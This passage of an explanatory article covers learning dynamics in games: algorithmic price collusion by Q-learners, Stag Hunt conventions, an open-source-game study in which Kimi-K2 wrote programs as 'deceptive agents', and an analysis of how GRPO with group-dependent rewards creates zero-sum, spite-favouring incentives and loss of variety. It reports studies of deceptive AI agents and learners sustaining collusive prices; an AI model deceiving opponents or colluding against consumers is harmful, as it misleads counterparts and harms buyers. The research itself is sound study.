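This behaviour arises because the agents rarely update the estimated value of an action they seldom take. While both agents invest, each occasionally tries keeping the money, which raises the estimated value of keeping it until one agent switches and the other soon follows. Both then keep their money in most rounds, so the estimated value of doing so falls quickly. They rarely invest, so the estimated value of investing stays near its old, high level, and they start investing again.

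For agents with identical starting values, Banchio and Mantegazza prove that defection is the only outcome if the exploration rate is at least

1 − √((2 − g)/g).

This is 18 percent for g = 1.2 and 67 percent for g = 1.8. At lower rates, some starting values lead to defection and others to a state in which the agents prefer investing at least half the time. With g = 1.8 and 10 percent exploration, the formula gives 99 percent. If the starting values differ, the equations can become chaotic, although the agents stay near a similar state.

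Cooperation disappears again if the algorithm updates every action's value at the same speed. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) reports that Asker and colleagues also found in simulations that stateless Q-learners collude because they update only the value of the action just played.

### Punishment or stale values

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that firms sustain by punishing anyone who undercuts. Calvano and colleagues argue that their learners collude in this sense, because they punish a price cut for a limited time and then gradually return to high prices. In the experiment the researchers analyse most closely, both learners played a best response to each other in about half of the sessions. On average, a learner lost only 0.2 percent of its payoff by not playing a best response. Banchio and Mantegazza, by contrast, prove that stale values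 can keep prices high without any punishment.

The two results are compatible because they concern different learners. Calvano and colleagues studied learners that remember prices and eventually stop exploring, while Banchio and Mantegazza studied learners that have no memory and never stop exploring. Both mechanisms could also operate in the same market.

Removing memory doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations. It makes punishment impossible, but it also reduces the number of values each learner has to estimate from 3,375 to 15, so each value gets far more updates and is less likely to become stale. A better test would keep the memory but update the values of all prices in every round, using the profit each price would have earned. If prices still stayed high, stale values couldn't be the cause.

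### Safe and efficient conventions

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can have the structure of a Stag Hunt, in which the outcome depends on the initial mix of strategies. Suppose some members of a population play tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action, while the rest always defect. Over 50 rounds, tit-for-tat earns 150 against itself and 49 against a defector. A defector earns 54 against tit-for-tat and 50 against another defector. Under the replicator equation, tit-for-tat therefore spreads if its initial share of the population is above 1/97, and defection spreads if that share is below 1/97.

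Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, looked for similar patterns among language models. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the opponent's code before it acts. The language model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs under three different instructions:

- *Payoff maximizers* try to get the highest score.
- *Cooperative agents* also seek a high score, but without deceiving or harming the opponent.
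- *Deceptive agents* may mislead the opponent when this helps their score.

In each of ten runs, the agents rewrote their programs over ten rounds, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the earlier results. The two games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs used throughout these examples, and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gains 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 whenever the opponent takes a coin of that player's colour.

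All three types of agent generally earned the most against cooperative agents, which the other two types exploited only moderately. Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then built an empirical game from the average payoffs and applied the replicator equation. In the Coin Game, payoff maximizers took over whenever the starting population was mixed. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a fully cooperative population and a fully deceptive one were both stable, so the starting mix determined the outcome. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that cooperation did better in this game because strategies like tit-for-tat are simple to write as programs.

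This study simulates selection rather than observing it. No agent reproduced, and no training changed the model's weights. As in any empirical game, the result also depends on which types the payoff table includes.

The types are also named after their instructions, which may not match their behaviour. Two agents with the deceptive instruction can still earn 3 per round by cooperating with each other, so the stability of a population with that instruction doesn't show that deceiving others is advantageous.

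### Relative payoff and spite

In a very large population, one member has almost no effect on the average payoff that determines which types spread, but in a small group, a member can gain an advantage by lowering the others' payoffs, even if it also lowers its own. Biologists call this behaviour spite. For example, an action that lowers its user's payoff by 1 and a single rival's by 2 raises the user's payoff relative to the rival's by 1.

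Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) show in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that GRPO can create this kind of selection in language models when an answer's reward depends on the other answers in its group. Rewards have this dependence when developers reward a model for giving varied answers.

Let K be the group size and rₖ the reward of answer k. The version of GRPO they analyse subtracts the group's mean reward r̄ but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An answer's advantage can be rewritten as

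rₖ − r̄ = [(K − 1)/K] · [rₖ − (sum of the other rewards)/(K − 1)].

Let own(y) be the reward that answer y can expect for itself, and ext(y) the total reward that the rest of its group can expect when y is present. Apart from the constant factor in front, GRPO on average credits answer y with

own(y) − ext(y)/(K − 1).

If the goal is to raise the group's average reward, the correct credit for an answer y is own(y) + ext(y). GRPO instead scores each answer by its reward minus the mean of the others, which gives its effect on the others, ext(y), a weight of −1/(K − 1) instead of +1. These scores always add up to zero, so the answers are in a zero-sum tournament.

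Ordinary rewards are unaffected. If a checker scores each answer separately, ext(y) is the same for every answer, and adding a constant to every answer's credit doesn't change the expected update.

With two answers, the first one's advantage is (r₁ − r₂)/2. Any bonus that both answers receive for being different cancels out. Some methods instead multiply an answer's quality q by 1 + λd, where d is the distance between the answers and λ sets the strength of the bonus. The advantage is then

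½(q₁ − q₂)(1 + λd).

Two answers of equal quality get an advantage of zero, whether they are different or identical. When the qualities differ, a larger bonus only increases the advantage of the better answer.

In the Stag Hunt, the weight can change which convention wins. Suppose each answer in a group is a choice of stag or hare, and its reward is its average payoff against the other answers. If the model chooses stag with probability x, switching one answer from hare to stag changes that answer's expected reward by 3x − 2 and raises the others' expected total by 3x.

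| Weight on the others' rewards | Stag gets more credit than hare when x is |
|---|---|
| +1 (group objective) | above 1/3 |
| 0 (own reward only) | above 2/3 |
| −1/7 (GRPO, K = 8) | above 7/9 |
| −1/3 (GRPO, K = 4) | never, for any x below 1 |
| −1 (GRPO, K = 2) | never |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the group objective favours cooperation by 3 − 2x, where x is now the probability of cooperating, while GRPO with two answers favours defection by 5.

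#### Tests on a language model

Gao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, to choose among four options worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each answer also earned a bonus of λ times the share of other answers in its group that chose a different option. If option i has worth fᵢ and probability xᵢ, and w is the weight from the previous table, the option's credit is

fᵢ + (1 + w)λ(1 − xᵢ),

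up to a constant. The policy should settle where all options still in use have the same credit. With K = 2, w is −1 and the bonus disappears. The next table shows the results for λ = 1. The corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward.

| Method | Predicted probabilities | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, K = 2 | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 100%, 0%, 0%, 0% |
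| GRPO, K = 4 | 87.5%, 12.5%, 0%, 0% | 87.8%, 12.2%, 0%, 0% |
| GRPO, K = 8 | 79.2%, 20.8%, 0%, 0% | 79.7%, 20.3%, 0%, 0% |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 53.7%, 28.7%, 13.8%, 3.7% | 54.1%, 28.5%, 13.6%, 3.8% |

Gao and colleagues could calculate an exact prediction for 12 runs. In each, the differences between the trained and predicted probabilities summed to at most 0.018 across the four options.

A second test used GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions and people's answers from different countries. The model answered as a randomly selected adult from a given country, and the goal was to reproduce that country's distribution of answers. The reward for answer i was 2tᵢ, where tᵢ is the share of people who chose it, minus the share of the other answers in the group that were also i. The credit for answer i is then 2tᵢ − (1 + w)xᵢ, where xᵢ is the model's probability of giving it. With the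 correct weight of w = +1, credits are equal when the model's probabilities match the human shares. GRPO with K = 2 has w = −1, which leaves only 2tᵢ, so the most popular answer should take over.

The table gives the squared error on 510 new questions after 200 training steps. The untrained model's error was 0.20.

| Method | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
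| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

With two answers per group, GRPO made the model much worse than before training. On 97 percent of test items, at least 90 percent of the model's samples gave the same answer.

Developers can sometimes correct the problem by increasing the diversity bonus, such as by a factor of three when K = 4. This can't work when K = 2, because the bonus cancels. It also fails in general when the reward multiplies quality by distance. Some rewards that depend on the group cause no trouble. Gao and colleagues conclude, for example, that rewarding answers for agreeing with the majority changes only the step size.

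These experiments support the prediction about relative payoff, but they don't show a model learning to harm others. The model generates each answer in a group without access to the others. In the survey task, two identical answers reduce each other's reward equally, so GRPO with K = 2 doesn't discourage repetition.

### Loss of variety

When payoffs are fixed and one action earns the most, the replicator equation drives out all the others. Gao and colleagues saw a similar loss of variety in open-ended writing. They trained the same model with a reward that multiplied quality by distance from the other answers, and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. They then tested it on NoveltyBench, which counts how many of ten answers to the same prompt are meaningfully different.

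| Model | Different answers out of ten | Quality score of the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, K = 2 | 2.65 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, K = 2 | 4.56 | 8.51 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the GRPO model answered 23 in seven of ten samples. Its first answers scored highest, as expected if training moves probability towards the single best answer. Increasing the diversity bonus made the model's answers more alike, in line with the two-answer formula.

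Team-GRPO preserved variety without an entropy bonus because its reward falls as an answer becomes more common. The exploration bonus in softmax Q-learning has a similar effect. Training can therefore preserve variety, but only if rarer answers are given an advantage.

Variety can also disappear when no answer is better than another, as in the earlier examples of GRPO and population-based training.

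### From frequencies to dispositions

The dynamics predict how often an agent takes each action in the game it was trained on. The same frequencies can come from different dispositions, which are broader tendencies that also cover situations the agent hasn't met. For example, two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, and so do two unconditional cooperators. The two strategies differ only in how they respond to defection, so in a population containing only these players, both earn the same payoffs and selection favours neither.

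The two explanations of high prices differ in the same way. If we stop all learning and then cut one firm's price, a learner that has acquired a punishment strategy will respond, while one without memory will keep charging its preferred price. The memoryless learner reacted earlier only because it was still updating its value estimates. We can't tell from a record of high prices which kind of learner we have.

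Training also shapes behaviour less reliably in situations that rarely occur. In the experiment that Calvano and colleagues analysed most closely, the learners lost an average of 0.2 percent by not playing best responses in the situations they reached, but 1.8 percent across all possible situations.

Some evidence suggests that predicted frequencies carry over to new prompts in neural networks. In the four-option experiment, the probability of each option on held-out prompts was within 0.004 of its probability on the training prompts. The survey results also come from questions the model hadn't seen. But the new prompts had the same format and purpose as the training prompts, so these results support only a claim about new examples of the same task. For a different task, the outcome depends on what the network's shared parameters carry over, which the replicator equation doesn't describe.

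To infer a disposition from predicted frequencies, we first need evidence that the policy has settled, because an agent that is still cycling may act differently later. We then need to test the fixed policy in new situations, changing the partner, the payoffs and the task description separately. An agent that stops cooperating when cooperation no longer gives it the higher payoff is probably responding to incentives, while one that continues may have learned a more general habit of cooperating.

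The inference then holds for the range of situations tested. A model trained with GRPO in a tournament would count as spiteful only if it also lowered both another agent's payoff and its own in tasks where doing so earns no reward.
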